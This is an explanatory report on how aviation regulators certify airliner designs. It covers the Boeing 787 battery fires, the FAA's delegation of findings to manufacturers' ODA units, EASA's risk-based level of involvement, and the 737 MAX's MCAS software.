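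To predict how often cells would vent, GS Yuasa used its record with about 14,000 similar cells in industrial equipment, none of which had failed. After some adjustments, the companies estimated about one venting event in ten million flight hours.

The 787 fleet had flown fewer than 52,000 hours when two batteries failed within ten days. On 7 January 2013, a battery caught fire in a Japan Airlines 787 parked in Boston, after the passengers and crew had left. The aircraft had flown for only 169 hours. Nine days later, another 787 made an emergency landing at Takamatsu in Japan after its main battery failed in flight. Two events in 52,000 hours is one every 26,000 hours, about 385 times the predicted rate. At the predicted rate, the expected number of events was

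**52,000 × (1 ÷ 10,000,000) = 0.0052**

If events occur independently at a constant rate, the chance of seeing two or more, given that expected number, is about 1 in 74,000. Two events are too few to estimate the true rate precisely, but they make the prediction very hard to defend.

The NTSB accepted that GS Yuasa's statistical method was normal for parts that work under similar stresses. But it found no documented comparison of how the industrial cells and the aircraft cells would be used. For example, an aircraft battery goes through repeated changes of altitude, unlike a battery in a factory. So the 14,000 cells, though good evidence about industrial equipment, were much weaker evidence about the 787.

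#### The test

Boeing believed that a short circuit would not spread, partly because of one test that GS Yuasa ran in November 2006. Technicians drove a steel nail through a charged cell inside a complete battery. The cell heated up and released smoke, and the neighbouring cells grew warmer but did not vent.

GS Yuasa ran this development test, which the FAA had not required, only once. It used a preproduction battery at a temperature typical of the equipment bay in flight, not at the battery's maximum of 158°F. It also left the battery's case ungrounded, although on a 787 the case is grounded (electrically connected to the aircraft's structure). The later qualification tests included external short circuits, overcharging, complete discharge and storage in high heat, but none of them drove a cell into thermal runaway.

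There were other warnings. In the same month as the nail test, a development battery caught fire while charging at a supplier's building, and investigators suspected an internal short circuit followed by overcharging. In July 2009 a single cell vented during a test of the whole electrical system. Boeing later cited the 2009 event as further evidence that failures did not spread, but the NTSB rejected this because the test had not been designed to check whether they did.

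After the fires, American and Japanese investigators repeated the nail test under different conditions. The NTSB's *Safety Recommendation* (2014), a letter to the FAA, describes the American tests, and the NTSB's full report gives the Japanese results.

| Test | Starting temperature | Case grounded | Runaway spread |
|---|---|---|---|
| GS Yuasa, 2006 | Typical of flight | No | No |
| NTSB, 2014 | 52–57°F | Yes | No |
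| NTSB, 2014 | 158°F | No | Yes, to all cells |
| Japanese investigators | 158°F | Yes | Yes |
| Japanese investigators | 86°F | Yes | Yes |
| Japanese investigators | 86°F | No | No |

In three of the six tests, thermal runaway spread. Heat and grounding both seem to have made this more likely, though six tests are too few to separate their effects with confidence. The runaway did not spread in one of the tests with a grounded case, so correcting the grounding alone in 2006 might not have exposed the problem. GS Yuasa would have needed to test several batteries, including some under the worst conditions they could face in service.

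#### The approval

GS Yuasa and Thales carried out the analyses and tests. Boeing's engineers and Boeing employees authorised to act for the FAA reviewed them. The FAA's own engineers approved the certification plan, including its tests, and accepted the safety assessment as a way of showing compliance. Delegation alone cannot explain the failure, because federal engineers had reviewed the critical documents themselves.

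They had approved the plan in January 2007 and told Boeing to proceed, more than eight months before the FAA issued the final special conditions. Boeing had to keep the plan up to date, and the FAA could have insisted on a new test once the conditions were final. It did not, because both the FAA and Boeing read the second condition narrowly. At an NTSB hearing in 2013, their representatives testified that they had thought it applied only to failures that produced smoke and fire. They had also believed that only overcharging could cause an uncontrolled rise in temperature or pressure, which made a test of an internal short circuit unnecessary on their reading.

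The whole argument depended on the assumption that a failure in one cell would not spread, but Boeing's safety assessment did not state this explicitly or justify it. Boeing's authorised employees and FAA engineers missed the omission in several reviews. The minutes that the NTSB could obtain of monthly meetings between Boeing and the FAA record no discussion of it. No document linked each special condition to the hazards, the assumptions, the design requirements and the test meant to prove compliance. The NTSB concluded that such links would probably have revealed the missing test, but the FAA's instructions to its engineers at the time Boeing applied did not call for them.

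Draft FAA guidance that Boeing said it had followed also recommended extra caution in the analysis or design when a critical assumption could not be fully justified. Boeing could have assumed that the failure would spread and designed the battery to contain it, as it did after the FAA grounded the American 787 fleet in January 2013. The new design had more insulation between cells and a steel enclosure with a duct to carry smoke and gas out of the aircraft. The special conditions did not require the enclosure, but it was useful because investigators never established what caused the first short circuit. The NTSB found that GS Yuasa's manufacturing process could introduce defects that could cause a short circuit, while France's accident investigators stressed that the root cause remained unknown.

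The NTSB blamed Boeing for not designing against the worst effects of a short circuit, and the FAA for failing to identify the deficiency. A joint FAA–Boeing team reported in March 2014 that the 787 was "soundly designed" and that both organisations had effective ways of finding and correcting problems. The team reviewed the whole aircraft, so its conclusions do not directly contradict the NTSB's, but it was also judging its own organisations' work.

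### Bringing in outside experts

Some of the knowledge the FAA needed in 2007 was available elsewhere. Lithium-ion batteries in phones and computers were already overheating or exploding after internal short circuits, and a national laboratory had published a manual in 2006 on testing electric-vehicle batteries to destruction. In May 2014 the NTSB recommended that the FAA set up, where practicable, a panel of independent technical experts to advise on how to certify new technology. It wanted the panel to start as early as possible in a project, when its advice could still affect the choice of tests.

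That August, the FAA replied that it was arranging internal meetings to decide how to act on the recommendation. It later formed a technical advisory board for the recertification of the Boeing 737 MAX. Lynch (2022) reported in *FAA Expanding Use of Review Boards for Aircraft Certifications* that by March 2022 the agency was extending the approach to projects involving a range of aircraft.

Such a board can add knowledge the review team lacks, and its members do not have to wait for an engineer to recognise a problem and ask for help. But they may still miss an assumption that the applicant has not written down. The NTSB separately recommended that, when a design involves special conditions, the FAA should require applicants to discuss their key safety assumptions at the planning meetings and show how they have validated each one.

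## How the agency decides what to check itself

FAA engineers reviewed the critical documents for the 787's batteries themselves, but they cannot do this for every system on an airliner. In its standing instructions on type certification, the FAA acknowledges that heavy workloads limit its staff's involvement to "a small fraction of the whole". Each project team therefore decides early which compliance findings FAA engineers will make. It *retains* these and *releases* the rest to designees.

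### What the FAA keeps

Team members read the applicant's design descriptions and plans to find where their attention would be most useful. They must be directly involved in any decision critical to the aircraft's safety or to whether it complies. The agency always does some work itself, such as writing special conditions, developing issue papers, and deciding whether a design that departs from a rule is equally safe. The team also checks other findings itself if an error would seriously affect safety, or if the requirement or the method of showing compliance is complex. It also considers the applicant's experience and internal processes, and how much it trusts the applicant and the designees.

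The team can release everything else, so engineers need a reason only when they keep a finding. They may still want to take part in released work to supervise a designee or learn about the aircraft, but the FAA tells them to plan their participation so that it does not delay the project. This constraint is a drawback for an agency whose engineers have sometimes struggled to understand new systems.

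The FAA divides findings into three categories when it plans its engineers' time. It accepts some from designees without further review. Designees also make the findings in the middle category, but FAA engineers may check them, with anything from a quick look to a full evaluation of the designee's methods. The FAA makes the remaining findings itself, although a designee may recommend approval. The instructions for this sorting deal mainly with individual designees. FAA's *Organization Designation Authorization Procedures* (2025), a separate order, covers authorised company units.

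The FAA tells the applicant which findings it has retained, but not which released findings it plans to review. The applicant therefore has to prepare every file as if an FAA engineer might review it. If engineers discover mistakes in one finding, they can start reviewing others that they had meant to accept.

The FAA's criteria are sensible, but they have no scores or thresholds. Two teams could reasonably disagree about whether to retain the same system, and a team short of engineers has an obvious reason to release more.

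### What the law forbids the FAA to release

American law lets the FAA delegate findings to qualified private individuals, withdraw a delegation at any time and reverse their decisions. In December 2020, after two crashes of the Boeing 737 MAX, Congress restricted the FAA's freedom to delegate. Investigators had questioned, among other things, engineers' assumptions about how pilots would react in an emergency, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Legislative Reforms to Commercial Aircraft Certification*.

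The U.S. Code's *Issuance of certificates* restricts delegation for any feature of an airliner whose failure, alone or combined with other failures, could have hazardous or catastrophic results. The FAA may not delegate a compliance finding on such a feature, or the review of a safety assessment that the certificate requires, until it has "reviewed and validated" the underlying assumptions about human factors. For example, if a company's assessment assumes that pilots will recognise a fault and switch off the system within a few seconds, the FAA must satisfy itself that they would do so before it delegates the finding.

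This restriction is narrower than a ban on delegating new or dangerous technology. It covers a novel feature only if the feature's failure could be hazardous or catastrophic, and the FAA may delegate even that feature once it has validated the assumptions. Routine tasks are exempt, and the FAA decides which tasks are routine. The restriction also covers only assumptions about people. Boeing wrongly believed that a short circuit would not spread from one battery cell to the next, but that assumption concerned heat and chemistry, so this provision would not have required the FAA to test it before delegating the work.

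### The European procedure

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA), which approves aircraft designs for the EU, has a more formal method. Its *level of involvement* is the set of tests and documents it chooses to check itself, and how deeply it checks them. Rule 21.B.100 requires EASA to base this choice on risk. EASA publishes the rule with its official guidance in *21.B.70 Certification specifications*.

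The applicant first divides the project into *compliance demonstration items*. Each item is a group of tests, analyses and documents that EASA can assess separately, such as the work to show that a windshield withstands a bird strike. Together, the items must cover every requirement that applies to the design. The applicant rates each item and proposes how much of it EASA should check. EASA then accepts the proposal or records its reasons for departing from it.

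An item is either novel or not. It is novel if the technology, the requirement or the way of showing compliance is new to the industry, to the applicant or its subcontractors, or to EASA's own specialists. A technology that other manufacturers have used for years is therefore novel for a company trying it for the first time. Even a company with past experience may have to call an item novel if it has not passed on its knowledge internally.

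The applicant also has to decide whether the item is complex. An item may be complex because the requirement calls for subjective judgement, the test results need a lot of interpretation, or the analysis is sensitive to its assumptions and could leave only a small safety margin. If the applicant is changing an existing system, it rates the complexity of the change, not that of the whole system.

EASA rates the company's record as high, medium, low or unknown. It draws on audits, earlier projects and the company's performance while EASA is getting to know the new design, and it shares the data with the company. Where it can, it rates the company separately in each technical discipline, since a company may be good at structures and poor at software. EASA rates a newcomer's record as unknown, which counts the same as low.

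Together, these ratings give the likelihood that the design breaks a requirement without anyone noticing. This is different from the likelihood that a part will fail in flight.

| Item | Applicant with a high rating | Applicant with a medium rating | Applicant with a low or unknown rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither novel nor complex | Very low | Low | Medium |
| Only one of the two | Low | Medium | High |
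| Both novel and complex | Medium | High | High |

The applicant must then judge how serious an undetected error would be. An item is critical if, for example, a failure could contribute to a hazardous or catastrophic condition, or if the design appreciably affects the pilots' displays, controls or alerts. Severity and likelihood together determine the risk class.

| Likelihood of an undetected error | Item is not critical | Item is critical |
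|---|---|---|
| Very low | Class 1 | Class 1 |
| Low | Class 1 | Class 2 |
| Medium | Class 2 | Class 3 |
| High | Class 3 | Class 4 |

In class 1, EASA does not verify the company's work on the item during the project. In class 2, it typically reviews a small portion of the data and attends few tests or none. In class 3, it reviews a large amount of data and attends some tests. In class 4, it also interprets the results in detail and attends many tests. EASA is involved in a few subjects whatever the class, including the parts of the flight manual that need its approval. It can also move an item up or down a class if it records a justification.

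If a highly rated company tested a familiar kind of windshield by firing a bird at it, the item would probably be in class 1, even though a broken windshield could injure the pilots. If the company replaced the test with a computer simulation for the first time, the item would move to class 3, even for the same windshield. The method would be novel and probably complex, so EASA would have much more reason to doubt the evidence.

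EASA deliberately kept the method simple. In its reply to comments on a draft of *Criteria for the determination of the Agency's level of involvement*, it said it had chosen not to add weighting factors for novelty or complexity. The drawback is that a slightly unfamiliar display and an entirely new way of controlling an aircraft both count as novel.

EASA's method has an advantage over the FAA's staffing formula, which starts from the hours that past reviews took. An item's risk class depends on the design and the company, not on how many engineers are free, so a staff shortage does not make an item look safer. But EASA does not define a "small portion" or a "large amount" of data in hours, so a short-staffed team could leave an item in class 3 and read less of its data.

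### One function, two applicants

Suppose two companies each design software that automatically pushes an airliner's nose down when the aircraft is close to stalling (losing lift because the wing meets the air at too steep an angle). One company has a high rating in every relevant discipline, while the other has never certified an aircraft.

More detailed guidance on the ratings from EASA (2024) lists new functions in flight-control systems as possible examples of novelty, and control laws that respond continuously to the aircraft's movement as examples of complexity. Under the guidance, an item is critical if it alters how the aircraft handles. The software is therefore novel, complex and critical for both companies.

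For the experienced company, the first table gives a medium likelihood of an undetected error, and the second puts a critical item with that likelihood in class 3. For the newcomer, the likelihood is high, so the item is in class 4.

In class 3, EASA's flight-control specialists may review the most important safety analyses and watch a few selected tests. An EASA crew flies an agreed subset of the test points, and the agency joins selected flights and simulator sessions that examine how pilots use the system. In class 4, the specialists watch most of the certification tests, the crew flies many of the test points, and the agency takes part in all the work needed to establish compliance with the human-factors requirements. EASA reviews the same software more closely when it comes from the newcomer because the agency has no evidence of how well the newcomer checks its own work.

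Besides lowering a company's risk class, a good record can help it qualify to certify some changes itself. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2019/897* (2019) allows this for approved design organisations making certain major changes. The changes must have limited novelty, and the company must first have performed satisfactorily on similar ones with EASA involved. The new software would be unlikely to qualify.

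### If the applicant describes the design wrongly

These results depend on how the applicant describes its own design, and the applicant stands to save time and money if EASA checks less. The table shows how the class of the anti-stall software changes with that description.

| Description of the software | Experienced company | Newcomer |
|---|---|---|
| Novel, complex and critical | Class 3 | Class 4 |
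| Complex and critical, but not novel | Class 2 | Class 4 |
| Critical, but neither novel nor complex | Class 1 | Class 3 |
| Novel and complex, but not critical | Class 2 | Class 3 |
| None of these | Class 1 | Class 2 |

If EASA accepts the experienced company's mistaken claim that the software is neither novel nor complex, it reviews none of the data instead of a large amount. The same mistake by the newcomer lowers the class only from 4 to 3. Even if the newcomer gets all three ratings wrong, EASA still reviews some of its work. The method is therefore most vulnerable to errors by the companies that EASA trusts most. These errors can be honest, since engineers who have adapted a function from an earlier aircraft may see it as familiar.

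EASA still has good reason to trust a proven company more. The company's rating is evidence of how often it makes mistakes, and ignoring it would force EASA to take engineers away from weaker applicants. But a good average record is less informative about an unusual item, where a wrong description does the most damage.

EASA has several safeguards. It sets the class only after its specialists are familiar with the project, and they can compare the applicant's ratings with published examples for each discipline. An applicant that is unsure must lean towards caution, for instance by classifying an item as critical if it cannot yet tell whether a function affects the aircraft's handling. However, when the reasoning is obvious, the applicant may state whether an item is novel, complex or critical without explaining why, which leaves a specialist little to challenge.

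EASA may also examine any compliance data, whatever the risk class, and it samples project files when it audits a design organisation. These checks can catch an item wrongly rated class 1, but an audit may come after the company has finished its tests. EASA tells the company its level of involvement in advance, so the company knows which items the agency does not plan to verify. The FAA avoids this by not disclosing its plans for reviewing released findings.

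American law has another safeguard that depends less on the company's own ratings. A company seeking a new or amended type certificate for an airliner must tell the FAA about any system that changes the flight path or airspeed without a command from the crew, even if the FAA has delegated the findings. The company must disclose how the system works, what it is for and how it can fail, as set out in the FAA's *Submittal and Disclosure of Safety Critical Information by Applicants*, a notice signed in March 2026. This rule would cover the anti-stall software even if the company considered it routine and harmless. The company must also report any failure it expects to be hazardous or catastrophic, but that requirement works only if its own analysis is right.

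A correct rating does not guarantee a good review. EASA's guidance for electrical systems gives lithium batteries as an example of novelty. The 787's battery was also critical, and arguably complex because three companies shared the work. It would therefore have been in class 3 even for a company with the best record. EASA's engineers would have looked at it closely, but they might still have missed the unstated assumption, as the FAA's did.

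### If the design changes

A correct rating can also become wrong when the design changes. Suppose the experienced company adapts its software from an earlier aircraft, and at first the software can move the tail surfaces only slightly. The company rates it complex but neither novel nor critical, and EASA agrees, which puts it in class 1. Flight tests then show that the aircraft needs a stronger push, so the engineers let the software move the surfaces much further. The software is now critical and should be in class 2, or class 3 if the stronger version counts as novel. Unless somebody reopens the rating, EASA will still check nothing. Boeing and the FAA misjudged a flight-control system on the 737 MAX in a broadly similar way.

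Under rule 21.B.100, EASA must update its involvement when new information appreciably changes the risk. The applicant must report any difficulty or event that might have this effect. EASA expects several such changes in a large project, and wants both sides to prevent decisions about its involvement from causing delay. The pressure to avoid delay may discourage engineers from reopening a rating late in the project, when a higher class could mean more tests. The process also depends on the applicant recognising when a modest software change has altered the risk to the whole aircraft.

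The 2020 law lets the FAA look for such changes without waiting for a report. The agency must set several milestones during certification at which it reassesses whether changes have made a system novel or unusual. Applicants must also disclose new information that would materially alter what they have already submitted, which the FAA interprets to include anything that might affect its decisions on delegation. They don't have to report speculative ideas, but should report a design change once they are more likely than not to adopt it.

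The FAA suggests that applicants write the milestones into their certification plans and tie them to documents such as hazard analyses and safety assessments. In the anti-stall example, a review after the flight tests would let FAA engineers ask why the software had become more powerful. But the March 2026 notice is not legally binding. It is the third in a series of interim notices that began in November 2023. The FAA was still working on the regulation to implement the law more than five years after Congress passed it.

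## Approval work done by company employees

When the FAA delegates a compliance finding on a large airliner, an engineer employed by the manufacturer usually makes it. The manufacturer wants the certificate, but by law the engineer represents the head of the FAA while making the finding and must act independently of the company.

The law that lets the FAA delegate findings does not entitle even a well-qualified company to this authority. According to the FAA's *Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ); Airmen Certification (AC) Organization Designation Authorization (ODA) policy* (2026), the agency first considers its workload with the company, what it would gain by delegating, and whether it has the staff to manage the arrangement. A shortage of FAA staff, the main reason to delegate, can therefore also be a reason to refuse.

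### From individual designees to company units

Congress first allowed this kind of delegation in the 1920s, according to *Section 103 Organization Designation Authorizations (ODA) for Transport Airplanes Expert Panel Review*, a study of Boeing that Congress required after the 737 MAX crashes. For decades the FAA relied mainly on individual designees. Some were independent consultants and others worked for manufacturers, but the FAA chose and appointed each of them. At the end of 2025 the Aircraft Certification Service still had 1,889 individual designees.

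In 2005 the FAA issued a rule creating the Organization Designation Authorization (ODA), which expanded the narrower delegations that some companies already held. Under an ODA, the FAA appoints a company to run a unit of its own employees, who make findings on the agency's behalf. The company chooses these unit members. Boeing received its first ODAs in 2009. By the end of 2025 there were 63 ODA units under the FAA's Aircraft Certification Service and nine more under its Flight Standards Service.

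Units can hold authority for work such as new designs, modifications, production, parts and repairs. In 2025 the FAA added the testing of pilots and mechanics. NATA's *FAA Updates ODA Procedures for Part 135* (2025), an article by a trade association for aviation businesses, reports that the FAA will eventually reduce the number of individual designees in favour of units, because the agency finds organisations more efficient to manage.

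Each of the 63 units can have many members. Boeing's had more than 1,000 when the Section 103 Expert Panel studied it, and FAA policy sets no upper limit. The FAA had 728 engineers, or one for every 2.6 individual designees and between 11 and 12 for each unit. These ratios are rough, because some designees and unit members inspect parts or do administrative work, and FAA engineers have other duties.

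### One delegated finding

Suppose an airliner manufacturer with an ODA for new designs wants one of its structural engineers to make findings on windshields. She must have the training and qualifications an individual designee would need for that work, and a record of integrity in her dealings with the FAA. She also needs enough time and authority for the role, and no conflicting duties.

The company selects her under a procedure in its manual, but the FAA must approve the choice. Congress tightened this step after the MAX crashes. The FAA also assigns advisers to unit members at companies with this type of ODA (FAA, Federal Register, 2025). It first did so in 2021 for engineering and flight-test members at Boeing, General Electric and Pratt & Whitney, according to its *Crosswalk*, a guide to changes in its delegation policy. Companies with other types of ODA have more freedom. The FAA reviews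 their choices of new members for the first two years, then expects to reduce its involvement unless problems arise.

The company's design team then fires the bird at the windshield and writes the test report. The unit member receives the report together with the drawings, the agreed test plan and the record showing that the test pane matched the drawings. She may also have witnessed the test. She checks that the bird had the right weight and speed, that the mounting was realistic, and that the results support the company's explanation of how the windshield meets the rule. If she is not satisfied, she sends the report back. Otherwise, she signs a form recording the finding, which counts as the FAA's own.

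She must use the same care and judgement the FAA would, but the FAA may never read the report. The company sends it regular accounts of the unit's activity and the results of internal audits. Under the Code of Federal Regulations, the company must also keep the data behind the unit's design approvals for as long as it holds the ODA, and the FAA may inspect its records and facilities at any time and for any reason.

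If FAA staff find the unit member's work poor, they record the deficiency and require the company to correct it. The company must also have a procedure for removing her. The FAA can suspend or end all or part of the company's authority whenever it chooses. In July 2025, 74 ODA holders were active and one was suspended, according to the FAA's *Organization Designation Authorization (ODA) Webinar* (2025). Suspending a large manufacturer's authority would be much harder in practice than in law, because the FAA would have to make thousands of findings itself or let the company's projects stop.

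### How the FAA supervises a unit

Before a company receives an ODA, its senior managers sign a memorandum committing the ODA unit to act in the public interest in aviation safety. The company also writes a procedures manual for the FAA to approve. A full-time employee, the ODA administrator, makes sure the unit follows the manual. Every calendar year the company must audit the unit and evaluate each member's performance. The FAA renews the authority every two to five years.

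The FAA oversees each unit through an *organization management team* of staff with experience in the unit's work. The team reviews the manual, reads the company's audits and samples its approvals. The rules for both the units and the teams are in Order 8100.15, which the FAA reissued as Revision C on 1 October 2025.

Revision C changed how the FAA decides what to sample. The agency used to inspect each unit fully on a fixed schedule and write an annual record of supervision. It now spreads its checks over one to four years, according to its *Questions and Answers (Q&A)* (2025). The period is shorter for units with a poor record or complex authority. The checks cover eight parts of the unit's system: the manual, records, unit members, training, internal audits, corrective action, continuing legal duties, and the delegated work itself.

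For each type of delegated work, the FAA sets a minimum number of checks by multiplying the severity of a possible mistake by its likelihood. It then adjusts for the size of the unit, using 10 to 40 per cent of the members who do that work. If the percentage translates directly into checks, and 100 members approve structural data, FAA staff would check 10 to 40 of them in each round. The team can add checks if it sees a risk.

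The FAA measures likelihood by counting the problems that a unit has been told to correct but has not yet corrected, with extra weight for systemic ones. This can be misleading, because a unit that looks hard for its own mistakes may have several corrections open, while a unit with lax audits may have none. If the oversight team is also too busy to find the lax unit's mistakes, the formula will give that unit fewer checks. The FAA's wider assessment of each company, which includes its culture and its system for improvement, may offset this. The agency also plans to revise the formula as it gains experience.

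Revision C also dropped the requirement for engineers on the oversight team to visit the company. Engineers can review test reports just as well from a distance, but without a visit they are less likely to learn that a unit member has too little time for the work, or that colleagues have stopped asking him awkward questions.

It is too early to know whether the new system works better. Companies had 12 months to submit revised manuals and the FAA had 15 months to approve them, so the transition should end in about January 2027. In its 2024 scorecard for ODA holders, which gave the last results from the old system, the FAA found lower performance and more cases of non-compliance, including significant ones. A new scoring scale may explain part of the fall in performance. FAA staff were also more involved in projects, so they may have found problems they would previously have missed.

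### Interference with unit members

A unit member who rejects a test report may delay an aircraft that her managers have promised to a customer. US law therefore forbids an airliner manufacturer from interfering with its unit members, and the FAA applies the same rule to every ODA holder. Interference includes any act that a reasonable person would see as an attempt to influence a finding. Other work that conflicts with the member's FAA duties also counts, even if nobody intended the conflict. A company may not change a member's pay, duties or place of work to punish her for reporting interference.

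Company employees who do approval work for the FAA can report interference to the company, the FAA oversight team or an FAA hotline. The company must let them speak to FAA staff about anything without asking permission. It must also ask each of them once a year, anonymously, whether they know of any unreported interference. The FAA's *Updated Policy on Organization Designation Authorization (ODA) Holder Interference* (2024) sets a deadline for each stage of an interference case. The FAA later moved most of this policy into Revision C.

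| Stage | Deadline |
|---|---|
| Company tells the oversight team about the report | 2 business days after learning of the incident |
| Company completes its investigation | 30 days after the report |
| Company sends the results to the oversight team | 15 days after completing the investigation |
| Oversight team proposes a response | 30 days after receiving the results |
| A central FAA review team agrees or disagrees | 30 days after receiving the proposal |
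| Oversight team gives the company the FAA's position | 15 days after the review team's decision |

An interference case takes about four months if everyone uses all the time allowed, and the company can ask for more. That may be too slow to help a member under pressure to sign this week. The company also investigates itself first, even if the member went directly to the FAA. The central review team's job is to check that the facts support any finding of no interference.

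The FAA can penalise the company by fining it or withdrawing its ODA, and a supervisor at an airliner manufacturer can personally face a civil penalty. But the rules work best against open threats. A member who gets a smaller pay rise a year after rejecting a report would find it hard to prove that the rejection was the reason. The Section 103 Expert Panel found that Boeing had reduced the opportunities for retaliation by reorganising its unit, but that some remained, particularly in decisions about pay and the order of furloughs.

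The rules can also discourage useful conversations. Some Boeing employees told the panel that they hesitated to discuss compliance with unit members, and that colleagues could see a heated technical argument as interference. If design engineers avoid unit members until the test report is ready, the members cannot point out a bad test before anyone runs it.

### Why the FAA delegates so much

The FAA could not replace these people quickly. Even if only half the members of Boeing's unit were engineers, the agency would need about 500 more engineers to do their work. It hired 60 in fiscal 2025. At that rate, hiring 500 would take more than eight years if nobody left. Experienced engineers are also in limited supply, and many already work for the manufacturers.

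Unit members also know the product. A member who has worked on three generations of windshield may remember that an earlier pane cracked at its edge, and can ask the designer what has changed. An FAA engineer who covers several manufacturers would have to find this in the files. Unit members can start work as soon as a report is ready, while FAA engineers may have a backlog.

The safety record provides some support for delegation. In the decade before Mead's 1993 testimony, company employees were already making many of the findings, and investigators attributed few severe airliner accidents to the aircraft itself. Direct federal review does not guarantee safety either, as the Boeing 787's batteries showed. However, a good accident record cannot show that delegation works as well as federal review would, because manufacturers have their own strong reasons to avoid crashes.

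Whether units save the FAA effort is less certain. The FAA expects the new units that test pilots and mechanics to need about as many core overseers as individual designees doing the same tests would. If the same is true of design work, the FAA benefits from having company employees make findings, but organising them into units saves it little supervision.

### What the FAA loses

Delegation can erode the skills of the FAA's own engineers, which may matter as much as the more obvious problem of conflict of interest. Engineers learn to judge safety analyses by working through many of them. If the FAA delegates most analyses of a certain kind, its engineers get less practice, and after some years they may be unable to tell good ones from bad. The agency then has a sound reason to delegate the rest. Something close to this had happened by 1993 with the 747-400's flight management system.

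This could happen again with newer subjects. In August 2025 the FAA presented a list of specialties, under the heading "Expanding Delegation", that included cybersecurity, human factors and the safety analysis of whole systems. The FAA can delegate work in these fields and still build its own expertise, but only if it keeps enough difficult cases for its engineers to learn from.

Delegation also depends on the company having the expertise the FAA lacks. The Section 103 Expert Panel judged that Boeing had enough unit members but that their experience was declining, because many senior people had left or retired during the pandemic. Those who remained had less time to train their successors. The panel found a similar loss of experience among the FAA staff who oversaw them. The FAA division responsible for the largest airliner programmes has about 250 staff, or one for every four members of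 Boeing's unit, and not all of them supervise it. That ratio may be adequate if both groups are experienced, but it is much riskier when new unit members are learning the job from overworked colleagues and new FAA staff are still learning to supervise them.

### Judging people instead of designs

Downer (2009) argued in the discussion paper *Watching the Watchmaker* that even an agency with enough staff would have to delegate. Drawing on the sociology of science and technology, Downer examined how the FAA approves aircraft designs and concluded that any regulator of an advanced technology faces an unavoidable limit on what it can know. It must leave technical questions to people with more *tacit knowledge*, the understanding that comes from doing a job and that nobody can fully write down. The regulator then works at a distance, by deciding whom to trust. The journal article *Trust and technology*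 makes the same case.

The windshield test shows why this is plausible. Someone must judge whether the laboratory frame holds the pane the way the aircraft would, and whether an odd reading comes from a faulty sensor or the start of a crack. A written procedure can help, but someone must still judge whether it suits the pane being tested. The people best able to make these judgments have usually spent years designing and breaking windshields. On Downer's account, more staff and more documents would not make up for a lack of that experience.

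The FAA now checks eight parts of a unit that does delegated work under an Organization Designation Authorization (ODA). Seven concern how the company is organised, and one concerns the delegated work itself. The agency also looks for integrity and a good safety culture in companies that apply for an ODA. EASA similarly checks less of a design if the company has a good record.

But regulators might work this way only because it is cheaper. To show that they have no choice, one would need evidence that capable outsiders with enough time and full access still cannot find the errors that insiders miss. FAA engineers overlooked the missing test of the 787's batteries, as Downer would expect. The NTSB's investigators, who had not designed the battery either, later identified the omission, although they knew that the battery had failed. The FAA specialist who intervened over the Boeing 777's crack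 stoppers did not have a known failure to work from, but did have a tip from industry.

The FAA could test the argument more directly by asking experienced engineers from outside the company to repeat a random sample of delegated findings without seeing the unit member's conclusions. If they found serious technical errors, the limit would largely be staffing. If they found only paperwork errors, and technical faults in the same systems later appeared in service, Downer's case would be much stronger. The FAA could hire some of these engineers from industry. They would bring tacit knowledge, although it would go out of date unless they kept practising.

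If regulators judge people well, the companies that score highest in the FAA's assessments should later need fewer corrections to their approved designs, after allowing for the number and difficulty of their projects. The low accident rate of airliners cannot settle whether regulators judge well, because it may be due more to long experience with similar aircraft in service than to regulators' judgment. *The Aviation Paradox* (Downer, 2016) discusses the role of this experience.

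Even if Downer is right, a regulator still needs its own technical experts. It can learn whether a company deserves trust only by comparing some of the company's judgements with the facts, which takes technical expertise. A company may also keep its reputation after the engineers who earned it have left. If experienced unit members retire and their replacements make more mistakes, the manual, training records and organisation chart may look the same as before. An FAA engineer who regularly redoes the work behind a few of the unit's findings is more likely to notice the change.

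## The 737 MAX and the reforms that followed

Boeing applied to certify the 737 MAX in June 2012. The FAA approved it on 8 March 2017 by amending a type certificate that dated from 1967. On 29 October 2018, a Lion Air MAX crashed into the Java Sea 13 minutes after leaving Jakarta, killing all 189 people on board. On 10 March 2019, an Ethiopian Airlines MAX crashed six minutes after leaving Addis Ababa, killing 157. The worldwide grounding that followed lasted 20 months, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Federal Aviation Administration Oversight of Boeing*.

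The FAA asked 28 specialists from its own staff, NASA and nine foreign authorities to examine how it had certified the flight controls. This team, the Joint Authorities Technical Review, published its findings in *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (2019). Democratic staff of the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure spent 18 months on a harsher account, *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020). The Department of Transportation's Inspector General, who audits the FAA, also published several reports.

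### What the software did

In both accidents, a faulty sensor triggered new flight-control software, the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS). The MAX had larger engines than earlier 737s and handled differently in some manoeuvres. Without MCAS, it might not have met the FAA's handling rules. The software moved the horizontal stabiliser, a surface on the tail, to change the force pilots felt on the control column.

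MCAS took its data from one of the aircraft's two angle-of-attack sensors, which measure how steeply the wing meets the air. If that sensor wrongly indicated a steep angle, the software pushed the nose down in normal flight, and could do so repeatedly.

Pilots could stop MCAS with two switches that cut electrical power to the stabiliser, but they first had to work out what was happening. The day before the Lion Air crash, a mechanic fitted a refurbished sensor to the same aircraft. MCAS activated on the next flight, and a third pilot who happened to be in the cockpit told the crew to use the switches. The captain recorded several warnings in the maintenance log, but not the use of the switches. The next day's crew fought more than 20 activations before losing control. On the Ethiopian aircraft, which had no known technical problems, MCAS activated four times.

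### How its authority grew

Boeing first designed MCAS for tight turns at high speed. During flight testing it found that the MAX also behaved unacceptably near a stall at low speed, so it extended the software to cover that case. Because the stabiliser has less effect at low speed and must move further, Boeing raised the limit on how far MCAS could move it in one activation from about 0.6 degrees to 2.5. The chair of the Joint Authorities Technical Review described a change from "a relatively benign system to a much more aggressive system".

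Boeing assumed that a pilot would recognise an unwanted activation within one second and respond correctly within another three. MCAS moved the stabiliser at 0.27 degrees per second, so in that time it would travel

**0.27 × 4 = 1.08 degrees**

Boeing expected pilots to overcome a movement of this size without difficulty. The original limit would have stopped the stabiliser after a little over two seconds, before the pilot was expected to react. Under the new limit it could move for about nine seconds, so safety depended much more on whether pilots reacted within the expected four seconds.

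The evidence for the three-second reaction time was poor. The figure came from FAA guidance for test pilots, who know which fault to expect and how to respond. It dates from at least the 1960s, when crews watched their autopilots more closely. The Joint Authorities Technical Review found no studies that supported it. A NASA study of working airline pilots had found much longer reaction times, even for abnormal events that the pilots expected.

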